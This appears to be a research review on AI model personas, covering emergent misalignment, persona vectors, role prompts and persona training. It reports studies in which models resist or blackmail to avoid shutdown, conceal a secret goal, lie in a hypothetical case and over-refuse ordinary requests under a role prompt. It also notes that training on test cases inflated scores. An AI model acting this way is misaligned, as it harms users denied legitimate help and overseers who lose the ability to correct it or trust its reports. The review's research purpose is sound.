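The best-known evidence is an unexpected result in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, such as saying it wished to dominate humans. The original GPT-4o gave none on those questions. On the persona account, the model took on the character of someone who secretly sabotages code, and such a person is more likely than others to be malicious in general.

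Other research supports this reading. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports the same effect with reinforcement learning and with several kinds of synthetic data. The researchers compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after training and found several features associated with misaligned personas. The misbehavior increased when they strengthened one of these, the "toxic persona" feature, and decreased when they weakened it. According to Marks and colleagues, the same feature responds to quotes from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Qureshi reports, in notes to a podcast interview with the researcher Owain Evans, that a model in OpenAI's replication wrote in its reasoning that it needed to adopt a "bad boy persona".

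Training examples that are harmless individually can together give a model a harmful persona. Evans and colleagues trained a model on 90 innocuous biographical facts, such as a taste for Wagner, that together fit Adolf Hitler. The model took on a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned. Preference labels could combine in a similar way, with many harmless choices giving the model a character that no labeler had in mind.

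Such results are easy to explain after the fact, so predictions made before an experiment would be stronger evidence for the persona account. If the insecure code had not made GPT-4o malicious, a supporter of the account could have said that most insecure code comes from careless programmers who mean no harm. Many of the flaws in the training data look deliberate, though, which makes that explanation less convincing. One proponent estimates that about a sixth of the examples give every user full access to a file when nobody asked for it.

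Inoculation prompting comes closer to a controlled test because it changes only the request and keeps the response the same. When the user explicitly asks for insecure code, training on the same code no longer makes the model broadly malicious. Writing the code now suggests a character who follows instructions. Marks and colleagues compare this to a child who learns acting rather than bullying from playing a bully in a school play.

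Tan and colleagues (2025) showed in *Inoculation Prompting* that the method can separate two traits. They trained a model on answers written in Spanish and in all capital letters, with a prompt stating that the model always speaks Spanish. After training, when the prompt was removed, the model still used capitals but answered in English.

A familiar role may affect a model's persona differently depending on where the role appears. If a developer trains a model on a doctor's cautious answers with the prompt "You are a family doctor", the prompt accounts for the caution, and the Assistant may not become more careful elsewhere. If the role appears only in the labelers' instructions, nothing in the model's text accounts for the caution, so it may spread to the Assistant's general behavior. No experiment here tests this with roles, but a developer should still decide whether the role is meant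 for one job or for the whole persona.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) argues that how far a behavior spreads depends on how the persona prompted during training relates to the default one. It also cites a case reported by OpenAI in which a quirk trained into one persona surfaced throughout a deployed model, so a prompt doesn't always confine what a model learns to one persona. The spread may be predictable, though. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that, for a given pair of domains, the relationship between persona changes inside and outside the training domain was similar across model families and sizes.

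### Persona vectors

Researchers can also measure traits inside a model. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen and colleagues (2025) prompted models to show a trait such as sycophancy and then to avoid it. They defined the trait's persona vector as the difference in the model's average internal activity between the two conditions. Adding this vector to the model's activity strengthens the trait. After fine-tuning, a model's shift along a vector correlated with how strongly it showed the trait (r = 0.76 to 0.97). The same vectors track changes caused by prompting and by training, which supports the idea that both methods select among existing characters.

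Labels may mostly adjust traits the model already acquired in pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors taken from early stages of pretraining still steered the finished model. Post-training changed how strongly the model expressed a trait, and most of the suppression happened during direct preference optimization, which trains the model on comparisons.

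That adjustment can still change behavior a lot. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* added a desired persona to a model's pretraining from the start. By the end of pretraining, the model scored 52.1% on a test of constitutional values, compared with 49.3% for an ordinary model, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most of the benefit appeared only after post-training. A developer may therefore need both text that portrays the character and training that brings it out.

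Meta's experience suggests that human feedback can help a model stay in character. Its annotators mostly judged how engaging responses were, but they also marked responses that broke a character's instructions and edited some of them. Violations, such as using the wrong tone or losing a personality trait, fell from 26.6% to 5.8% over seven versions of the model. Meta changed much else between versions, so the whole drop can't be attributed to the labels.

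### Conflicting labels and inconsistent stage directions

Marks and colleagues discuss a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 3 + 5 = 8. It worked out that it does, answered "No", and then corrected itself. Their best guess is that the model had learned both that the Assistant answers "No" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic and that the Assistant is knowledgeable. They compare the model to an actor who receives inconsistent stage directions and can't turn them into a believable character.

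If that is right, conflicting labels might also make a model incoherent. Bayes' rule shows how this could happen. Suppose a model trains on one cautious response about the tablets and one direct one. The table gives the chance that each of three characters would have written both responses.

| Character | Both users sound confident | The worried user gets caution and the confident user gets the schedule |
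|---|---|---|
| Gives the cautious response 90% of the time | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Chooses at random | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Matches the user's mood 90% of the time | 0.09 | 0.81 |

When the conflict has no visible pattern, the erratic character fits best. It is only 2.8 times as likely as the careful character to have written a single pair of examples, but about 27,000 times as likely to have written ten such pairs. When the conflict follows the user's mood, a character who tells people what they seem to want to hear fits best.

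This calculation applies to demonstrations, which the language model imitates directly. Comparisons are different because the reward model averages conflicting votes first. If labelers split evenly over the tablets, the two responses get the same score, so training doesn't favor either one. Direct preference optimization averages votes similarly. Random disagreement in comparisons may therefore leave the persona vague without making it erratic. Conflicts that vary with topic or tone are a greater threat because averaging doesn't remove them.

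The link between label conflict and incoherence remains a hypothesis. Marks and colleagues' example concerns two traits, neither of which they trace to disagreement among labelers. It would count against the hypothesis if contradictions were no more common on topics where labels conflict than on others, or if a model trained on conflicting labels were as coherent as one trained on consistent labels with the same average gaps.

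A model might also resolve a conflict by ignoring one side. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) describes models that had to portray people with mixed views, such as a social liberal who supports military spending. The models often gave a single, consistent set of opinions instead, which was coherent but not faithful to the person. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because the training method explicitly rewarded consistency, which may have caused the behavior.

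### A character with little behind it

Labelers may also disagree because nobody has fully decided who the Assistant is. The 2025 essay "the void", by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, argues that the character was badly underspecified from the start. A pretrained model can imitate a well-known person because so much text shows what that person is like. Early developers instead asked models to imitate a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant before any such assistant existed. Those words describe how the assistant should treat users and almost nothing else about it, so models filled the gaps with science fiction and, later, with what people wrote about chatbots.

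An example from Marks and colleagues fits this argument. When they gave Claude Opus 4 the start of a thought about not revealing its secret goal, it continued with "making paperclips", a stock example from stories about dangerous AI. They think post-training is very unlikely to have encouraged this goal.

This argument strengthens the case for familiar roles. Labelers who read only "helpful, honest and harmless" also have to invent the rest of the character, and each may invent a different one. The role of family doctor includes priorities and limits that labelers already know and that appear often in models' training data.

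One reply is that developers have since described the Assistant's character more fully. Anthropic has trained Claude by having a model judge responses against a written description of Claude's character, so one fairly consistent judge replaces many labelers. But a fuller description may not be enough, because the character a model learns can differ from the one its developers wrote. For example, a model may write that it would accept being shut down and then resist shutdown in a test.

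Others defend the thin description on political grounds. Many people can accept an assistant that avoids obvious harm but would object if a company or a novelist chose a complete set of values for a system everyone uses. A familiar role doesn't remove this problem, since someone still has to choose the role and which version of it to use.

One reader of the essay suggested testing part of the argument by training a model to respond as Abraham Lincoln would, using his writings as the standard. Lincoln was one person, so the standard should be fairly coherent. If an invented character behaved less coherently than the Lincoln model, the way its developers wrote it might be the cause. The same design could compare a family doctor with "a helpful assistant", though the first role is based on many different doctors.

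### How much personas explain

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behavior its persona explains, and they describe a range of views. At one end, the language model only simulates the Assistant, much as an operating system runs a program, and all goals belong to the character. At the other end, the language model has its own goals and plays the Assistant to serve them. The more critical essay *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* calls persona theory an incomplete model of how AI behaves now and will behave in future.

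Some of Marks and colleagues' own evidence is hard to fit into the simplest version of their account. In one test, a user offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 a task it likes if a coin landed heads and a harmful task if it landed tails. The model then had to continue the user's message rather than reply as the Assistant. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across many versions of the test, the pretrained model usually gave the two results about equal chances. The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected text outside the Assistant's turns.

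Some habits also develop independently of the labels and the persona. Meta removed all emojis from responses before its reward model scored them, so using emojis could not raise a response's score. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. Meta attributes the rise to the model copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

Personas may explain less of a model's behavior as developers use more reinforcement learning, because longer training gives the model more chances to learn behavior that no character in its pretraining data showed. Marks and colleagues did not find their persona-based account less useful during 2025, when reinforcement learning expanded considerably, but they think this could change.

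They also describe how a model could become less coherent even if each response fits a believable character. Suppose the model can write as Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then reward it for answering most questions well but denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to write as a version of Alice who lies, or switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob's denial would be sincere, so a search for signs of lying might find nothing. Labelers who judged one response at a time would reward both solutions equally.

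## Whether a familiar persona makes a model behave more coherently

To measure whether a model's persona is coherent, a researcher has to change something about the conversation and check whether the same traits and values still predict the model's response. A single response isn't enough, because a model that answers one question about blood-pressure tablets like a careful doctor may answer the next one like a salesman.

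| What changes | Example | What a coherent "careful doctor" does |
|---|---|---|
| The wording | The user writes "can i quit my pills" instead of a polite paragraph | Gives the same advice |
| The task | The user asks for a leaflet about stopping the tablets | Puts the same warning in the leaflet |
| The length of the conversation | The user raises the tablets again after 30 messages | Still asks for the drug and dose |
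| The pressure | The user tells the model to drop the act and be itself | Gives the same advice, perhaps in a plainer voice |

A model that sent every user back to the prescriber, including one whose doctor had already written out a schedule for stopping, would pass all four tests. A fair test therefore also changes a fact that should affect the advice and checks that the advice changes.

A model can also keep a consistent style without keeping consistent values. For example, it could open every answer with the same reassuring words but give opposite advice to worried and confident users. A judge who looks only for a doctor's tone would still rate it as consistent.

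Models may reproduce a role's style more easily than its perspective. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a language model score eight models, including itself, as they played roles such as cardiologist. All eight scored higher on using a suitable tone and keeping their style across turns than on reflecting the role's perspective and value judgments. GPT-5.4, for example, scored 91 and 89 out of 100 on the two style measures and 68 on perspective. However, people often disagreed with the scoring model about style, so these scores are only weak evidence.

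### Giving a model a job in the prompt

Ji and colleagues ran that experiment mainly to find out how a role changes a model's work. They took requests from real chat logs in which users had assigned the model a role, and wrote a second version of each without the role. Both versions had the same task and checkable constraints, such as a fixed number of sentences. Each conversation then continued for up to five turns, with a language model playing the user. The table shows how many percentage points scores changed when the request included the role.

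| Model | Expert depth | Complete procedure | Consistency across turns | Following constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.3 | +16.1 | +7.6 | −28.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +10.2 | +4.3 | −20.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | +3.9 | +2.3 | −29.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −4.7 | +0.1 | −17.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +1.0 | +3.8 | −4.8 | −30.1 |

Three smaller Qwen models changed in much the same way as the large one. In one case, a user asked for code to predict sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries. Adding "as a data scientist" led the model to choose methods suited to rare events and to warn that the usual fluids can harm a patient with a brain injury.

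The measure closest to persona coherence is consistency across turns, which records whether a model kept to its earlier facts, decisions and level of detail. It rose for seven of the eight models, although Claude's score barely moved. But when judges from three other companies rescored 200 of the pairs, the direction of the change depended on the judge. The experiment therefore gives no firm evidence that a role makes a model more consistent. The evidence that models followed constraints less well with a role is much stronger, because a program checked the constraints and the loss was just as large after the researchers adjusted for length.

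Familiarity may have little to do with the gains in depth. Ji and colleagues did not compare well-known roles with obscure ones, and naming the role of data scientist also indicates what kind of answer the user wants. A request for "methods suited to rare events" might have worked just as well.

Zhang, You and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *R²A* of why one role prompt can help with some tasks and hurt with others. They divide the model's work into selection, in which it chooses a version of the persona that suits the task, and realization, in which it turns that version into a full response. In the tablet example, a model could fail at selection by playing the reassuring doctor when the situation calls for the inquisitive one. It could fail at realization if it rightly decided to ask questions but asked about the user's diet instead of the drug.

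Suppose a perfect response is worth 1 and a response that takes the wrong approach is worth 0. A model that picks the right approach 70% of the time, and then achieves 80% of the possible value, scores 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Of the 0.44 it loses, 0.30 comes from picking the wrong approach and 0.14 from carrying out the right one imperfectly. In practice nobody can observe which version of the persona a model has selected, so the researchers infer it from what the model does.

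Researchers gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, a prompt describing "a seasoned professional who is accountable for final outcomes". The professional asks for missing information, admits when a task can't be done, challenges false premises and yields only to better evidence. Each of the first three behaviors came with a reminder to proceed normally when it wasn't needed. The prompt raised scores in six of 12 tests and lowered them in the other six. When a request was unclear, the model asked for clarification 82% of the time, up from 71%. But when it had enough information, it answered 54% of the time, down from 73%. On a test of needless refusals, it refused 70% of requests, up from 21%.

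The researchers then tried 165 wordings of the prompt on 672 questions and found the same trade-off. Wordings that made the model better at intervening when it should generally made it worse at continuing the task when nothing was wrong. The role mostly made the model more cautious in general, a fault that a test of paraphrases would miss.

Training worked better than prompting. The researchers fine-tuned the model on descriptions of the professional, the principles and when they apply, and worked examples, then used reinforcement learning on tasks that didn't mention the persona. The trained model beat the original in 10 of the 12 tests. A model trained with reinforcement learning alone answered almost every question it had enough information for, but never asked for clarification when it needed more.

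That result is weaker support for teaching a persona first than it appears, because the first stage also gave the model more training and many worked examples. When the researchers used only the descriptions and principles, the model made the right first move 4.9 points more often when it had enough information and 8.0 points less often when it didn't. Describing the professional made the model more likely to answer, but no better at recognizing whether it had enough information. No one tested the four commitments without the professional, so the role itself may have added nothing.

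### Famous, anonymous and invented characters

Experiments with fictional characters test familiarity more directly, because a researcher can remove a famous name and keep the description. Peng and Chen (2026) did this in *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, using a Chinese benchmark of 77 characters. A scoring model rated each response from 1 to 5 on how well it fit the character's knowledge, behavior and speech. Without the name, GPT-4o's average fell from 2.88 to 2.79. Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 3.25 to 3.23 and Llama 3.1 405B hardly changed, and neither difference was statistically significant.

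These small effects probably understate how much familiarity helps. The researchers hid only the name of the character the model was playing, so a profile of Harry Potter would still mention Ron and Hermione, and a model could easily guess the name.

For GPT-4o, extra detail compensated for the missing name. Peng and Chen added a four-letter personality type, with definitions, to anonymous profiles of characters from a public database. GPT-4o's score rose from 2.80 to between 2.88 and 2.98, depending on the source of the type. Gemini's score rose slightly and Llama's fell slightly. Types that the models inferred helped about as much as types that people had voted for, so a developer may not need a famous character to get the benefit.

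Names mattered more in a test of reading comprehension. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026), a project on recognizing mock politeness, renamed the characters in 508 multiple-choice questions about fictional scenes. Four of the five models lost between 3.5 and 9.7 points on average, although the dialogue and relationships were unchanged. The fifth kept its overall accuracy. A familiar name therefore seems to give many models access to knowledge that the text doesn't contain, but the test didn't measure whether they can play a character consistently.

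*Quantifying and Optimizing Global Faithfulness in Persona-driven Role-playing* (2024) tested role-play and found that models were less faithful to original characters than to ones they had memorized. It also found that models satisfied a smaller share of a persona's statements when the persona had more of them. Adding detail may therefore reduce faithfulness, since a model can lose track of a long description that a familiar name would have summarized.

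There is less sign that familiarity helps with everyday roles. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (2023) tested 162 roles, most of them occupations, on 2,410 factual questions. The frequency of a role's name in books correlated only weakly with accuracy. The strongest correlation for any model was −0.23, meaning that the model was slightly less accurate with more common roles. No role made the models significantly more accurate than having no role. However, the researchers had already removed uncommon roles, so the experiment compared familiar roles with very familiar ones. It also measured knowledge rather than coherence, and a model can behave coherently while giving wrong answers.

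Naming a type of person and describing one can also have different effects. *Exploring the Impact of Occupational Personas on Domain-Specific QA* (2025) compared prompts that named a personality type from a theory of careers, such as "investigative" or "artistic", with prompts that described it. The scores differed substantially, which suggests that the name did not call up everything in the description. Both kinds of prompt lowered accuracy compared with no persona.

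An ideal experiment would have a model play a famous character, the same character thoroughly disguised, and an invented character with an equally rich profile, then run all four tests of coherence on each. The studies closest to this design tend to use only famous figures. For instance, *Stick to your Role!* (2024) studied the stability of values with 60 Tolkien characters and 50 well-known real people, such as Marilyn Monroe.

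### Keeping a role through a long conversation

A model can have a clear internal representation of a familiar job and still stop acting like someone who does it. In *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026) studied six occupational roles in two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each role, they subtracted a model's activity when it answered normally from its activity when it answered in the role, which gave them a vector like Chen and colleagues' persona vectors.

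The vectors were stable. When the researchers repeated the process 30 times, every vector was closer to its own role's average than to any other role's. This held even for a mergers lawyer and a professor of corporate law, who know many of the same things.

Behavior was less stable, with the models expressing their roles less and less over conversations of 30 turns. Adding a role's vector to a model's activity during generation, on top of the prompt, raised the share of single answers fully in role by 5 to 8 points wherever the text stayed coherent, but it did not slow the decline. The roles were ordinary occupations, so familiarity wasn't enough to keep the models in role. Obscure roles might have faded even faster, but Sampedro Mazon and colleagues didn't test any.

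In *ANIMASK* (2026), six models played characters in simulated story worlds, and they stayed in character longer when the prompt included a detailed written persona. With the persona, scores for the character's knowledge, relationships and traits averaged between 87 and 96 out of 100, and the typical run showed no decline. Without it, the models had to work out the character from the story so far, and they drifted from the persona as the story grew.

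The persona affected the model's decisions as well as its manner. In one story, a character named Sela investigated and confronted people where the same model without her persona waited or approached cautiously. The researchers excluded characters that failed a check for the persona's presence, about a third of them for one model, so the results on decisions cover only cases where the persona was present. Still, the study suggests that a full description can keep a character stable without relying on the model's prior familiarity with it. The results may also differ from those for occupational roles because of the models or the kind of conversation.

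### The Assistant Axis

The personas discussed so far came from prompts, but most users talk to a model's default persona. *The Assistant Axis* maps where that persona lies among 275 others, from editors and consultants to ghosts and swarms, in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers wrote five prompts for each role and asked 240 questions under each prompt, for 1,200 responses per role. They discarded responses that didn't express the role and averaged the model's internal activity over the rest.

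They then looked for the directions along which the roles differed most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to professional roles, such as reviewer and consultant. The default persona was only 3% of the way in from the professional end. On the other nine directions they checked, it was at least 27% of the way in from the edge. They defined the Assistant Axis as the difference between a model's average activity as the default Assistant and its average activity when fully playing other roles.

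The axis seems to come partly from pretraining. When the researchers pushed two pretrained models toward the Assistant end and had them complete "My job is to", the models more often described supportive professions such as therapist and consultant. This fits the persona selection model and suggests that developers already rely on familiar roles, even if their instructions don't mention any.

The axis separates helpful professionals from theatrical characters, which may simply reflect the kind of work that developers train chat models to do. It doesn't show that familiarity makes the default persona coherent, because ghosts and bards are familiar too, and they are at the opposite end from that persona.

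The researchers also measured how far models drift along the axis. Another model played the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, lasting up to 15 turns. The models stayed near the Assistant end when they helped with coding or writing, but drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. The user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77% of the variation in a model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its last response. Emotional disclosures and demands that the model reflect on its own nature tended to move the model furthest.

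Therapists are one of the human types associated with the Assistant, yet therapy-like conversations were among those that caused the most drift. A familiar role can evidently contribute to a persona without keeping the model in it. Anthropic describes constructing a persona and stabilizing it as separate tasks, and a developer who uses a role to construct a persona may still need another method to stabilize it.

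One such method, activation capping, sets a minimum for the model's position on the axis. If the minimum is 10, the method raises a position of 7 to 10 and leaves a position of 12 unchanged. In Qwen and Llama, capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that assign the model a dangerous persona, without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability.

Position on the axis is an imperfect measure of coherence. A model that speaks more warmly to someone in distress may move along the axis while keeping the same values. The researchers found a moderate correlation (0.39 to 0.52) between distance from the Assistant end and harmful answers to a later request, but the role also mattered. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant end, but only models playing demons were especially likely to help with something harmful.

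### Training a persona into a model

Training can make a persona harder to dislodge than prompting can. Maiya and colleagues trained their 11 personas in three stages. In the first stage, they wrote about ten first-person statements for each persona, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter" for the humorous persona.

In the second stage, a larger model answered a set of prompts while following these statements, and the small model being trained answered the same prompts without them. Direct preference optimization then taught the small model to prefer the larger model's answers. In the third stage, the newly trained model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and held 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the results.

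To test whether the personas held up, the researchers told the models to stop role-playing and answer as their real selves. A classifier then tried to identify the persona from the response. Prompted personas often gave way to a generic helpful assistant, while trained personas were the most robust on average. In another test, the original model answered first, the user wrote "Tell me more", and the trained model continued. The table gives the classifier's score for the second answer, where 1 is perfect.

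| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two stages | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| All three stages | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The third stage helped, but it also added 12,000 training examples, so the improvement may come from the quantity of text as well as from the model's reflections on itself. Maiya and colleagues suggest varying the amount of text to test this.

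A classifier can also recognize a sarcastic or poetic persona from its style alone. When someone asked where to buy steroids, the caring, sarcastic, casual and poetic models each declined to help in their own style. The malevolent persona gives better evidence about values, because its constitution called for misleading advice. Llama's score on a broad test of knowledge fell from 67% to 54% after it learned this persona, but Qwen's barely changed. Some of the training answers were subtly wrong, so Llama's drop may partly reflect imitation of those answers.

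The researchers also report that a judge found the trained models' responses more coherent than prompted ones in 89% of comparisons for Llama, 93% for Qwen and 57% for Gemma. "Coherent" here means that a single response made sense given the persona, so a model could win every comparison and still give different advice to worried and confident users.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* comes closer to testing values. The researchers inserted short first-person reflections, based on a constitution, into about 10% of the documents in a model's pretraining data. They compared models that saw the reflections throughout pretraining with models that saw them only near the end. All the models learned from the same text, so the amount of training data can't explain differences between them.

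Starting early helped the values carry over to moral dilemmas that the training had never targeted. A 3-billion-parameter model given the reflections throughout training chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than one given them late. The gap was about 4 points for a smaller model with less pretraining. The larger early-trained models ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, whereas the others ranked learning and creativity highest.

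This experiment also distinguished the models' values from a surface habit of refusing harmful requests. When the researchers changed the format that marks the assistant's turn, the models became much easier to trick into answering such requests, but their choices in moral dilemmas barely changed. Further training on chemistry weakened both the habit and the values, although mixing in a small amount of the earlier safety data largely restored them.

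The voice of the reflections seems to have mattered. In a smaller version of the experiment, third-person reflections did little to improve results on a test of the constitution's values. That supports training a persona instead of just supplying facts about good conduct, but it isn't evidence that a familiar persona works better, because the researchers invented this one and wrote it into the data.

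Anthropic's research suggests the same. In an earlier test, models from across the industry sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested ways to prevent this in older Claude models. Training a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehavior on the test to about zero. The values carried over from giving advice to the very different task of acting under threat.

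Training directly on cases like those in the test was less useful because it improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. As *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June* points out, it also made the test a worse guide to how the model behaves elsewhere. Similarly, a developer who trained a doctor persona only on questions about tablets could be misled by its score on a test about tablets.

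### Traits that come with a role

A familiar role can also bring in traits that the developer doesn't want. According to Marks and colleagues, chat models draw on human characters and sometimes describe themselves as human. When asked why people crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie.

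A professional role could make such claims more harmful. For example, a patient may give more weight to advice about blood-pressure tablets from a model that mentions its years in practice. Ji and colleagues examined 321 responses in which the largest Qwen model had included unsupported specifics while playing a role. A third of the problems were statistics and a quarter were names of people or institutions, details that make an answer sound expert. The roles encouraged longer, more detailed answers, which led to more invention, but they did not clearly increase it beyond what the added length would explain.

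Human roles also give a model little guidance on how to respond to being copied, retrained or shut down, because no family doctor has had to make that decision. The model may respond with a human's fear of death, or imitate AIs in fiction. Claude Opus 4's secret goal of making paperclips suggests that models can imitate fictional AIs.

Marks and colleagues reply that developers can add better examples of AI characters to the training data, so that a model would have a type to draw on that was designed for its situation. An experiment by Berglund and colleagues suggests this could work, because text about a character was enough to change how a model played it. They trained the model on many versions of the statement that an AI called Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

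Answering in German is a simple habit, so the results in *Teaching Claude Why* are better evidence about values. Training older Claude models on fiction about AIs that behave well reduced misbehavior on the test of fictional dilemmas, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution. Some of those dilemmas involve the threat of a shutdown, a situation in which human roles offer little help.

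OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports much less encouraging results. Late in pretraining, the researchers trained a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs. The documents about bad behavior made the model behave worse in situations that resembled those documents, but these effects tended to disappear after the model learned to reason through problems. On more realistic tests of chat and agent behavior, the kind of document made no substantial difference.

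The persona in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* had a lasting effect on the models' choices in moral dilemmas, perhaps because they practiced speaking as the character from the start of training instead of reading about others late in training. But the models had at most 3 billion parameters and weren't trained with reinforcement learning. The paper lists as an open problem whether the persona would survive reinforcement learning, the stage in which OpenAI's effects may have been lost.
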